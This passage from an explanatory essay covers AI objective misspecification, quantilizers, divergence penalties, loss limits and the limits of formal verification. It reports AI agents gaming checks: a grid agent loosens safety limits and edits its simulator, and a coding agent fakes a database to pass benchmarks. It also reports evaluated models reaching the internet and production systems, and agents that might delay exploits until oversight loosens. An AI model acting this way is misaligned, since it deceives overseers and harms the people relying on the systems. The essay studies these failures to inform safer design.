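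The manager may also gain from an action in ways other than pay. If a hidden action could bring a private benefit of 25 euros, for example from stolen stock, the manager might choose that action even if it earned no pay, and a half share would guarantee the company nothing. Raising the share to 71% would restore a guarantee of about 8.60 euros. Once the possible private benefit reaches 75 euros, no contract guarantees the company anything.

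Carroll assumes that pay can't fall below zero, and he measures output from its worst possible level. Suppose instead that output can be negative, and that the manager has a gamble that takes no effort, earns 60 euros nine times in ten and loses 1,000 euros otherwise. The manager shares the gains but not the loss, so the gamble pays him 27 euros on average, which is more than he gets from the known action. After paying him, the company loses 73 euros on average.

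If the company knows that 1,000 is the worst possible loss, it can pay the manager a share of the amount by which output exceeds −1,000. The best share is about 15% by Carroll's formula. But the company would pay 166 euros for an ordinary output of 100, and could still lose up to 207 euros on average, so it would do better not to hire the manager.

If the manager could bear losses, the company could charge 75 euros in advance and let the manager keep all the output, good or bad. An AI system has no money of its own, so its owner would have to pay the fee and the losses.

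### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A designer who can't measure the real result can restrict how the agent chooses its actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's idea of a quantilizer, an agent that tolerates some error in its objective. The motivating example is an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and might cause a crash because its objective doesn't account for crashes.

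Suppose experienced engineers have drawn up 1,000 repair plans for a city, and a program scores each plan by the number of holes it would fill. A maximizer picks the plan with the highest score, while a quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q*, such as the top tenth.

Picking at random from the top tenth of 1,000 plans makes each of those 100 plans ten times as likely as a random draw from all 1,000. In general, picking from the top fraction *q* makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely, so the average harm can't exceed 1/*q* times the average harm of the trusted plans. Suppose one of the 1,000 plans would rupture a gas main and cause 1 million euros of damage, while the others do no harm. A random draw causes 1,000 euros of damage on average. The quantilizer causes at most 10,000 euros on average, even if nobody knows which plan is dangerous. A maximizer would cause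 1 million euros of damage if the dangerous plan had the highest score.

This limits only the average harm, so an unlucky draw can still rupture the main. A smaller *q* raises the average score but also allows more harm. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top tenth averages 0.95 and the top hundredth averages 0.995. Moving from the top tenth to the top hundredth therefore raises the average score by less than 5%, while the limit on average harm becomes ten times higher.

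The trusted plans must also do little harm even when their benefits aren't counted. Suppose engineers' plans often do serious damage but bring benefits that outweigh it. If the score ignores those benefits, a quantilizer may lose the benefits and multiply the damage.

Repeated decisions can defeat the limit completely. Suppose an AI system sets 20 switches, and one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations opens a dam. A trusted process that sets each switch at random would almost never open it. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 that handles the switches one at a time can choose the higher-scoring position for each. No position becomes more than twice as likely, but if the score favours the dangerous combination, the dam opens every time. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole sequence would at most double the risk. The designer can safely apply it to each choice separately if they know that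 each choice does its own harm and that the harms add up.

For a moderate *q*, a developer can build a quantilizer by drawing trusted actions and scoring them. If *q* is one in a billion, this requires drawing and scoring a very large number of actions. One participant in an exchange on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a penalty instead. They start from a reference policy, which is a trusted rule for choosing actions, and assume that the proxy has a correlation *r* with the true goal in the situations that this policy produces. If training raises the proxy by *G*, they prove that the true goal changes by at least

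[*G* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)] / *r*.

Both changes are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new behaviour departs from that policy. To calculate it, one divides how often the agent takes each action in each situation by how often the reference policy does, averages this ratio over the agent's behaviour, and subtracts 1. A quantilizer that picks from the top fifth takes each of its actions five times as often as the reference policy does, so its χ² is 4.

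The table applies this formula to quantilizers with *r* = 0.8 and proxy scores that follow a bell curve.

| Agent picks from | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed change in true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 1.40 | +0.25 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | −4.1 |

The last column is a worst case. If the proxy and the goal had a joint normal distribution, picking from the top 1% by proxy score would improve the true goal by about 2.1 standard deviations. But a designer can't tell from the correlation alone which case applies, so anyone who wants a guarantee of improvement should stop between the top 20% and the top 10%.

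If the agent does something that the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer limits the loss. Developers of language models usually penalise a milder measure, KL divergence, which depends on the logarithm of the same ratios. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail when the proxy has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

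For example, suppose the reward program mistakenly gives 1 million points to an output that the original model produces once in a trillion attempts. If a new model produces it once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 1,000 points, but it is no more useful. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, while χ² is about 1 million. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, in which case a KL penalty can work well, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

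The protection a penalty gives also depends on whether it applies to actions or to the situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues show that giving slightly less insulin at each step keeps an agent's actions close to the reference policy's but pushes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty based only on differences in actions can give a lower bound on performance on the true goal.

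In that simulation, where scores are in thousands of points, the reference policy scored −72.6 on the true goal. Training on the proxy with no penalty lowered the score to −599.0. With the usual KL penalty on actions, the agent scored −73.4. With a χ² penalty on situations and actions together, it scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true goal. The penalty helped less in a pandemic simulation, where it raised the score from −12.26 to −11.17, while training on the true goal reached −2.65.

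These scores use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who can't measure the true goal couldn't choose as well. The training software also only estimates χ², so the theorem's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a trained agent. And if the reference policy is itself dangerous, staying close to it gives little protection.

### Limiting how well the agent optimises

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that a designer may have to restrict a very capable agent. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them, and assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.

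Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One is the value the designer can get from an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's goals. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. The other is the value the designer gets when an agent with full knowledge of its environment optimises the best objective someone could write without knowing anything about the designer's goals. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. Performance is catastrophic if its average falls below a threshold the designer sets between the two baselines. If the threshold is at the higher baseline, anything worse than leaving the agent untrained counts as catastrophic, including much milder failures than the word suggests.

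One example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce the number of outages, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes make a large blackout more likely. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get even one code change accepted, let alone make both of these.

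Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's goals that a safe objective must contain. For example, suppose the possible outcomes fall into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one, but the designer doesn't know which. A very capable agent will find the highest-scoring outcome in whichever group it can reach, so the designer has to consider the highest-scoring outcome in every group. If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants at least a 50% chance of a safe result, the objective must contain about 2.3 bits of information per group, or 2.3 million bits in total.

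That is only about 290 kilobytes. A billion groups would require about 290 megabytes, which also seems feasible. Marklund and colleagues' formula depends on the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of it. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, this takes about 10 bits. They arrive at an impractical amount by supposing instead that specifying one outcome, such as a complete record of what a coding agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them.

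There could be far more than a billion groups, since any complete record of the future is extremely unlikely, so their assumption about generalisation is crucial. The basic theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, so an objective that ruled out one blackout would not help rule out the next. A second theorem allows clusters of outcomes, with all the outcomes in a cluster equally good. They argue that the amount of information stays large, but their illustration assumes that the agent can reach either every outcome in a cluster or none.

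Suppose a cluster contains 10,000 safe outcomes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being within the agent's reach. If the agent can reach either all of them or none, its chance of reaching any is still 1 in 1,000, and the designer needs a long list of alternatives. If the chances are independent, the agent can almost certainly reach at least one, and the designer only needs to identify this cluster. Keeping a grid running is probably closer to the independent case, because there are many ways to do it and an obstacle to one often leaves others open.

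The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what is attainable, although people presumably learn to value many things because those things are familiar and within reach. It concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible plan, but Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so it doesn't explicitly optimise an objective when people use it. They also suggest letting an agent keep learning what people want as it acts, which their theorem doesn't cover. The result is a good reason to distrust a fixed objective combined with unlimited ability, but it doesn't show that specifying a safe objective is impractical under realistic conditions.

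Their other main result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with limited ability. They start with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment, then let the agent favour those with higher proxy scores, subject to a KL penalty for departing from an even choice among them. A number λ sets how strongly the agent favours higher scores. They prove that if some of these policies really are better than others, some λ and some proxy together improve on the starting point, however little information the proxy contains.

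The theorem applies only if the designer has a suitable proxy, and even then the improvement may be tiny. It also doesn't show how to find the right λ. Finding it by trial and error would be risky because, in some of Pan and colleagues' simulations, performance fell abruptly once agents passed a certain level of ability.

The same formula implies a limit on harm, though Marklund and colleagues don't state it. If every proxy score lies between 0 and 1, no policy becomes more than *e*^λ times as likely as it was at the start, so average harm can't exceed *e*^λ times its starting level. That limit is about 2.7 times the original harm at λ = 1, 148 times at λ = 5, and 22,000 times at λ = 10. As with a quantilizer, the limit is useful only if the starting policies do very little harm.

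### Limiting the stakes

A designer can also limit the resources available to an agent. The city did this by capping pothole payments, and it didn't need to know the contractor's options or aims.

A position limit restricts how much of an asset a trader may hold, but it does not always cap the trader's losses. Suppose a trading program is limited to 1,000 shares. If it buys 1,000 shares at 50 euros each with its owner's money, it can lose at most 50,000 euros on them. But if it borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at 50 euros each, expecting to buy them back for less, its possible loss has no upper limit, because the price can keep rising. At a price of 500 euros, it would already have lost 450,000 euros.

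A deposit sets money aside before any harm occurs, which could deter companies that can't pay for the damage they cause. The company that stood to earn 100,000 euros from an agent with a 1% chance of causing 50 million euros of damage would lose money on average if an accident cost it a deposit of more than 10 million euros. Many companies couldn't raise that much, and it would still cover little more than a fifth of the damage. A deposit also can't pay for damage discovered after the company has got the money back.

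Developers can release a system in stages to limit the losses from a loophole before anyone finds it. If 100 people use the system and each has at most 100 euros at risk, they can lose at most 10,000 euros in total during the first stage. But a first stage without losses doesn't make the next one safe. If the system causes a loss in 0.3% of tasks, it still has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without one. If the developer then lets it handle 1 million tasks, it will cause about 3,000 losses.

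That calculation assumes the system behaves the same way at every stage. The pothole contractor made no holes while there were plenty from ordinary wear to fill, so a small trial would not have revealed the problem. An agent could also delay exploiting a loophole if it expects good behaviour to be rewarded with looser limits. Each stage therefore needs its own limit on loss, even if the previous stage went well.

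### When small losses add up

A limit of 100 euros per agent allows a loss of 1 million euros across 10,000 agents. If agents can copy themselves, just as the pothole contractor could register new companies, the total loss has no limit.

A single budget shared by all the agents can limit their total spending, but only if it works when many agents act at once. Suppose 10,000 agents share a budget of 50,000 euros, and each checks the balance before spending 100 euros. If they all check at the same moment, each check shows 50,000 euros available, and together they spend 1 million. To prevent this, the payment system has to reserve the money for one agent before it processes the next agent's request.

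Copies of one AI model may also all find the same loophole. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of finding a loophole worth 100 euros to each agent that finds it. If the chances are independent, about 100 agents find it, and the loss is about 10,000 euros and almost certainly below 15,000. If the agents are identical and either all or none of them find it, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing 1 million euros. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a reserve of 15,000 euros would be far too small if all the agents found the loophole.

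The harm can also exceed the sum of the individual limits. Suppose the agents spend their 1 million euros on a thinly traded token and triple its price. A lending platform holds 20 million euros' worth of the token as collateral and lends half its market value. At the higher price, the collateral seems to be worth 60 million, so the borrower takes 30 million. When the price falls back, the platform has lost 10 million euros, ten times what the agents spent. Eisenberg did something similar to Mango Markets, but here each participant stays within a small allowance.

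Losses can also compound over time. A fund that can lose at most 10% of its value each day can still lose about 96% over 30 days.

Carroll's approach also becomes weaker as the number of agents grows. Suppose two agents each receive half of their own output, and one can add 20 euros to its output by taking 30 from the other's. That agent gains 10 euros while the total falls by 10. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of two traditions in the study of incentives, the robust solution for a team is to pay each member a share of the joint result. If each agent received a quarter of the total, both would lose 2.50 euros from the transfer, so neither would make it. But the shares can't add up to more than the whole output. With 10,000 agents on equal shares, each gets at most one ten-thousandth, so an agent that adds 100 euros earns at most one cent and has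 almost no reason to do the work if it takes much effort.

A spending limit is also a poor guide to how much irreversible harm agents can do. Suppose a hospital keeps two copies of its records, and two agents each delete a different copy to save storage. The hospital could have reversed either deletion alone by using the remaining copy, but together they destroy the records. Neither agent has spent any money.

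The hospital needs its storage system to block the deletion of a record's last remaining copy. Limiting each agent to deleting one copy would not have helped, because each agent deleted only one. Protecting the last copy works for any number of agents with any aims, provided that they can delete records only through that system and that the surviving copy is readable.

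## What does a formal proof cover, and how have proved systems failed?

A storage system that blocks the deletion of a record's last copy protects a hospital only if the block works every time, including in situations nobody tested. Formal verification can provide that assurance. It needs a program or rule, a specification, a model of the environment, and a proof that the program or rule meets the specification whenever the environment behaves as the model describes.

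The city's software for paying pothole contractors is simple enough to show each part:

1. The program stores the number of filled holes, *n*, and the total paid in euros, *T*. Both start at zero. When an inspector records a filled hole, the program adds 1 to *n* and 50 to *T*.
2. The specification requires that *T* = 50*n* after every record.
3. In the environment model, records arrive one at a time, the computer adds correctly, and nothing else changes the two numbers.
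4. The proof works by induction. The equation holds at the start, because 0 = 50 × 0. If it holds before a record arrives, the new total is 50*n* + 50 = 50(*n* + 1), so it still holds afterwards. It therefore holds after any number of records.

Suppose the software stores the total in a 16-bit format that can't hold a number above 32,767. After 655 holes the total is 32,750, and the next payment should raise it to 32,800, which doesn't fit. A test of only the first 600 records would miss this error. An attempted proof would expose it, but only if the environment model describes how the computer actually stores numbers. If the model assumes that the total can grow without limit, the proof succeeds and the software still fails at the 656th hole.

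Now suppose the software stores numbers properly, but the contractor drills holes and then fills them. The program pays 50 euros for each one, as the specification requires, so the proof is correct but does not close the loophole.

The city could add a requirement that the program pay only for holes caused by wear. The proof would then fail, because the program's records don't distinguish worn holes from drilled ones. That failure would show the city that it needs evidence of how each hole arose. But an engineer could instead make the proof succeed by assuming in the environment model that all holes come from wear. The city would then have a proof of the property it wanted, even though the contractor could still drill holes and be paid for them.

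### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI coding agents, describes two gaps that can separate a proof from reality. The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements and what the people responsible for the program want. The model gap is the difference between the proof's model of the environment and the world in which the program runs.

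They distinguish both from an evaluation gap, in which a check accepts a program that breaks a written requirement in a situation the model includes, usually because the tests missed that situation. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every situation in the model, but it leaves the other two open.

In one example, an AI system had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values under names and returns them on request. The benchmark generated its values predictably from a starting number, so the system produced a store that kept only that number and recalculated each value when needed. It handled about six times as many requests and passed every correctness test, but it would have been useless to a customer with real data.

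Krentsel and colleagues find gaps in both the requirements and the benchmark. They admit they hadn't thought to write down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The benchmark also used predictable values, while real ones can be anything. They recommend fixing both, although unpredictable test values would probably have been enough to defeat this particular trick.

In another example, reviewers examined 141,006 evaluation runs of Anthropic's Claude models and found three in which models working on hacking exercises reached the internet and entered the production systems of three organisations. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a partner's misconfigured test environment provided it. The false assumption of isolation was a model gap. There was also a requirement gap, because the models had no rule requiring them to stop if their surroundings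 contradicted the instructions.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed for a system in an open, changing world. To show that a model omits nothing important, an engineer would need a fuller description of the world, which would be another model with the same problem. They allow exceptions for narrow tasks. For example, an engineer can completely specify the correct sum for each of an 8-bit adder's 65,536 pairs of inputs, although this leaves out the circuit's speed and power consumption.

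This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much loss an omission might cause. A designer can tolerate an incomplete model if a separate limit keeps the possible loss small.

### Why AI agents find the gaps

A coding agent writes a program, receives test results and error messages, and tries again. It can repeat this thousands of times while the requirements and the model stay the same. Each result gives it more information about what the check accepts. Krentsel and colleagues argue that this search will favour programs that satisfy the check over programs that meet the users' needs, even if the agent does not intend to cheat.

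Human programmers are also less likely to submit a database that stores nothing, because they know what databases are for. An AI agent may know this too, but Krentsel and colleagues warn that developers can't rely on it to use that knowledge when the requirements don't include it. More AI reviewers won't necessarily help, since they may work from the same incomplete requirements.

The evidence for this argument comes from individual cases, which don't show how often agents exploit the gaps. Thaman's results suggest that the rate varies a great deal between models. Still, the mechanism requires only repeated attempts and a fixed check, so it probably applies to many systems.

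A proof does prevent some of these exploits. Suppose an agent has to write a sorting program and instead writes one that recognises the test lists and returns memorised answers. The program passes the tests, but nobody could prove that it sorts every list. If a proof were required, the agent would have to look for an omission in the specification or an error in the model.

### A dishonest user in a login protocol

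In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. Each person encrypts a secret random number and sends it to the other, who proves their identity by decrypting it and sending it back. Needham and two colleagues later published a proof of the protocol, using a method called BAN logic.

Seventeen years after the protocol appeared, Gavin Lowe found an attack on it. Suppose Alice starts a session with Charlie, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Charlie can use Alice's replies to impersonate her to Bob. The fix is to include the sender's name in the encrypted part of one message, so that Alice would notice that a reply supposedly from Charlie had come from Bob.

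Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* called the earlier proof incorrect. Paulson's *The Descent of BAN* describes the problem as a disagreement about assumptions. Researchers traditionally assumed that all attackers were outsiders, but Charlie, the attacker in this case, is an insider. If Paulson is right, the error was in the environment model, and checking each step of the proof more carefully wouldn't have revealed it.

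Lowe's own model included an intruder who was also a legitimate user and could intercept and replay messages. He used a program called FDR to search for a sequence of events that broke the protocol in a small network, with one person starting a session and one replying. FDR found the attack on the original protocol and no attack on the corrected one. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger network would imply an attack on the small one.

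Lowe's proof also explicitly assumes that the intruder can't guess secret keys or alter encrypted messages. He warns that one common encryption method may let an intruder split an encrypted message into usable parts, in which case the proof doesn't apply. He also left out the steps in which users obtain each other's public keys, where researchers already knew of a different attack.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

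Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers, which follow a protocol to keep their copies of the data consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it with network and disk faults.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. The proofs assumed that this layer worked properly. Verdi's shim layer, for instance, assumed that one read from the network would return a user's whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash the server. It also deleted the old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data.

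One of the 11 bugs appeared in code generated from the verified program. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a verified function ran out of memory and crashed the server. The function's logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover its memory use.

Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet contained code to stop the system from carrying out the same request twice, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, because they had never meant the specification to guarantee the protection, and they added a note to the code to make this clear. It is still a fair example of a requirement gap, because users who expected the guarantee would have been misled.

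The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's package included a proving program that couldn't start because some of its files were incompatible. A separate tool ignored the resulting crash and reported success. With both bugs present, IronFleet's tools would approve any program, even one with a deliberately false claim. Here the computer hadn't checked the proof at all, so the problem was not in the requirements or the model.

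Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol errors in the verified systems during a study of more than eight months, and found none. They found 12 protocol errors among 555 bugs in a year of reports from four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger, do more and have many more users. The absence of protocol errors is still good evidence that the proofs worked, since these protocols are known to be hard to implement correctly.

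They explain this result by redundancy. A verified component can violate a property its developers set out to prove only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching one, which will seldom happen by accident.

This protection is weaker against an agent that keeps trying programs until one passes, because the search selects for matching mistakes. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly disabled parts of IronFleet's code and checked whether the result still passed verification. On the three functions they tried, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to remove the protection against repeated requests without failing the check. They had to tell the tool which functions to alter, but a capable coding agent could probably choose promising ones itself.

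### What the seL4 proofs guarantee

The best-known verified system is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the central program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. The seL4 project has proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes. For some configurations, it has also proved that the machine code matches the C code and that, without permission, one program can't change another's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets.

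seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware must work as the model describes. About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors must be correct, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must have loaded the kernel properly. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel.

This list has changed as the project has proved more. Klein (2009) also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. On some types of processor, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

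The project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in about 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every category of unverified code in the kernel. The contrast is informative because both kinds of code belong to the same kernel, although this is the project's own account.

The record of zero functional defects covers only departures from the specification, so code that correctly implements a badly chosen specification wouldn't count as defective. Sison (2026), who works on the verification of seL4, writes that what developers would expect from the kernel's manual "is not quite yet what's been proved". The project also runs tests on verified code, partly to check that the specification matches what its developers intended.

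### Processors that work ahead

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws in common processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker may be able to infer secret data from those traces by measuring how long later operations take.

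*Impact of Spectre* (Rueegsegger, 2018) reported that Spectre affected Muen, another kernel designed to keep programs apart. One of the two weak points was a memory access that came after a range check. In a model where instructions run strictly in order, the check keeps the access within its permitted range. But a real processor may start the access before it finishes the check, so correct program logic doesn't fully protect the data.

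The Meltdown vulnerability affected the seL4 kernel, according to *Crisis*, an article from the Australian research agency CSIRO. This didn't contradict seL4's proof of confidentiality, which covers only the channels in its hardware model. The seL4 project acknowledges that the model omits some channels, including timing channels. A customer who remembered only that the project had "proved" secrets couldn't leak would have had a false sense of security.

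CSIRO also described work on dividing the processor's shared resources so that programs in different groups couldn't observe each other's timing. This would have protected against Spectre attacks between programs, but not against Meltdown. The team has since tried to prove that seL4 prevents such timing leaks. Sison explains that these proofs rely entirely on a new hardware-software contract, which states what the processor guarantees to the programs running on it. If the processor violates that contract, secrets can leak despite the proof.

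### Testing a verified compiler against its rivals

The strongest independent evidence for verification comes from compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues described Csmith, which they wrote to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one version's result differed from the majority, its compiler was probably wrong.

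Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including several used for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six mistranslations in its front end, an early stage that the proof didn't cover. One test program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's translation evaluated it as false.

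Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of PowerPC processors. The model omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so the compiler could produce an invalid instruction. The next tool in the chain caught such numbers, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's verified middle stages, although they found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after six years of processor time spent on testing, they could no longer find any mistranslation in the version under development. Their testing tool, Csmith, was designed mainly to test the middle stages, so too little testing is an unlikely explanation for the result.

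Testing with Csmith doesn't show that CompCert was free of errors, since Csmith didn't generate programs with features such as text strings, decimal fractions or recursion. Regehr, who co-wrote the study, points out that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right. The errors in the front end led CompCert's main developer to extend the proof to cover much of the code responsible.

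### Assumptions that an agent can break

Proof removed a class of errors from these systems, and nearly all the remaining errors involved something the proof had assumed or left out, which makes them easier to find. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed at the assumptions and the tools, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found, without testing the verified code again.

But assumptions fail for different reasons. A cosmic ray may invalidate a proof about seL4 by changing a number in the computer's memory, but it does so at random. A pothole contractor gains 20 euros each time the assumption that all holes come from wear is false, so the city can't estimate how often that assumption will fail from its failure rate before the contract began.

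Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring important assumptions while a system runs, and deciding in advance what to do if one fails. The city might stop payments once fillings reach 150% of the previous year's total. If wear normally causes 400 holes a year, the contractor can claim for up to 600 in the first year, including 200 that it made. This limits the wasted payments to 10,000 euros.

The contractor can also exploit the monitor, because each year's limit is 150% of the previous year's fillings. The first year's 600 fillings raise the second year's limit to 900, so the contractor can make 500 holes and collect 25,000 euros for filling them. In the third year the limit is 1,350, and the wasted payments can reach 47,500 euros. The city could prove that its software enforces the 150% limit correctly every year, but the proof wouldn't prevent these payments. To keep the limit from rising,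 the city would have to base it on a number that the contractor can't influence, such as a count of holes from before the contract began.

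## Can formal verification close loopholes in laws and AI objectives?

A capable agent can exploit whatever a proof's specification or environment model leaves out. Some researchers still believe that verification can constrain very capable AI systems, as long as the environment model allows for what its designers don't know. Others apply related methods to tax and benefit law, where many rules are already close to arithmetic.

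### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only path that guarantees control over artificial general intelligence is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people. A year later, they and 15 other researchers published a more detailed proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The proposal combines a world model, which describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, with a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification in that model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

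Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir that has room for another 900,000 cubic metres of water. The specification requires that water never flow over the dam. The world model gives only an upper limit on the river's flow, 50 cubic metres per second. If the AI proposes to keep the gates closed for four hours, at most 50 × 14,400 = 720,000 cubic metres can arrive, so the verifier accepts the plan. Over six hours, 1,080,000 could arrive, so the verifier rejects a six-hour closure, even though an ordinary flow of 20 cubic metres per second would bring only 432,000.

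This model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. It can be quite crude and still support a guarantee, but the operator has to give up some safe plans.

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include probabilities where engineers can estimate them. Under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities can't be estimated, the model should contain a set of possibilities, and the verifier should check every one. They suggest treating human behaviour this way, since a model that predicted people accurately would itself be a general AI.

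They also show how doubts about the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1% per hour, this lower bound is 97.6% for a day but only 37% for 1,000 hours.

A range protects against loopholes better than an error rate does, because an AI system that searches thousands of plans may well favour those for which the model is wrong. If the true flow always stays within the range, searching doesn't help the AI, because the verifier has already allowed for the worst case. The guarantee then holds whatever the AI's goals and abilities, and nobody has to understand its internal workings. This is the best argument that verification can deal with unknown loopholes.

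Verification then depends on finding a range that contains the truth and is narrow enough to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues are optimistic, partly because an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But the AI's model might be encoded in a neural network that nobody can interpret. It also might not be enough for a verifier, which has to be right about every plan it approves rather than only the plan the AI chooses.

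### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

*Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. ARIA planned to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow domain.

ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning phase of the £59 million programme, shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, its leaders explained that they expected ordinary AI development to produce many of the abilities they had planned to fund, and thought they would probably have selected no team (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for writing and checking formal models.

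The programme then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to verify important software and hardware. ARIA says eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for systems in real use. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

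Some of the earlier work continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. But the revised thesis reports no working gatekeeper, and the programme ends in late 2027.

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate for automatically verifying programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI models had to write both a program and its proof from a specification, they succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages for which proof checkers exist. Production code is harder to verify. *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* (2026) includes a set of specifications for a widely used cryptography library, some of which take a human expert days to verify. GPT-5-mini reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs,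 but it is a small model, and stronger ones would presumably do better.

When proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the specifications. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will still have to check.

### Viruses, chatbots and Mars landers

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from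 about 50% to 40%.

He also accuses advocates of the approach of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that this is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications can allow a small probability of harm. Martinez Suñe is right about their paper, although Tegmark and Omohundro's wording makes the criticism understandable.

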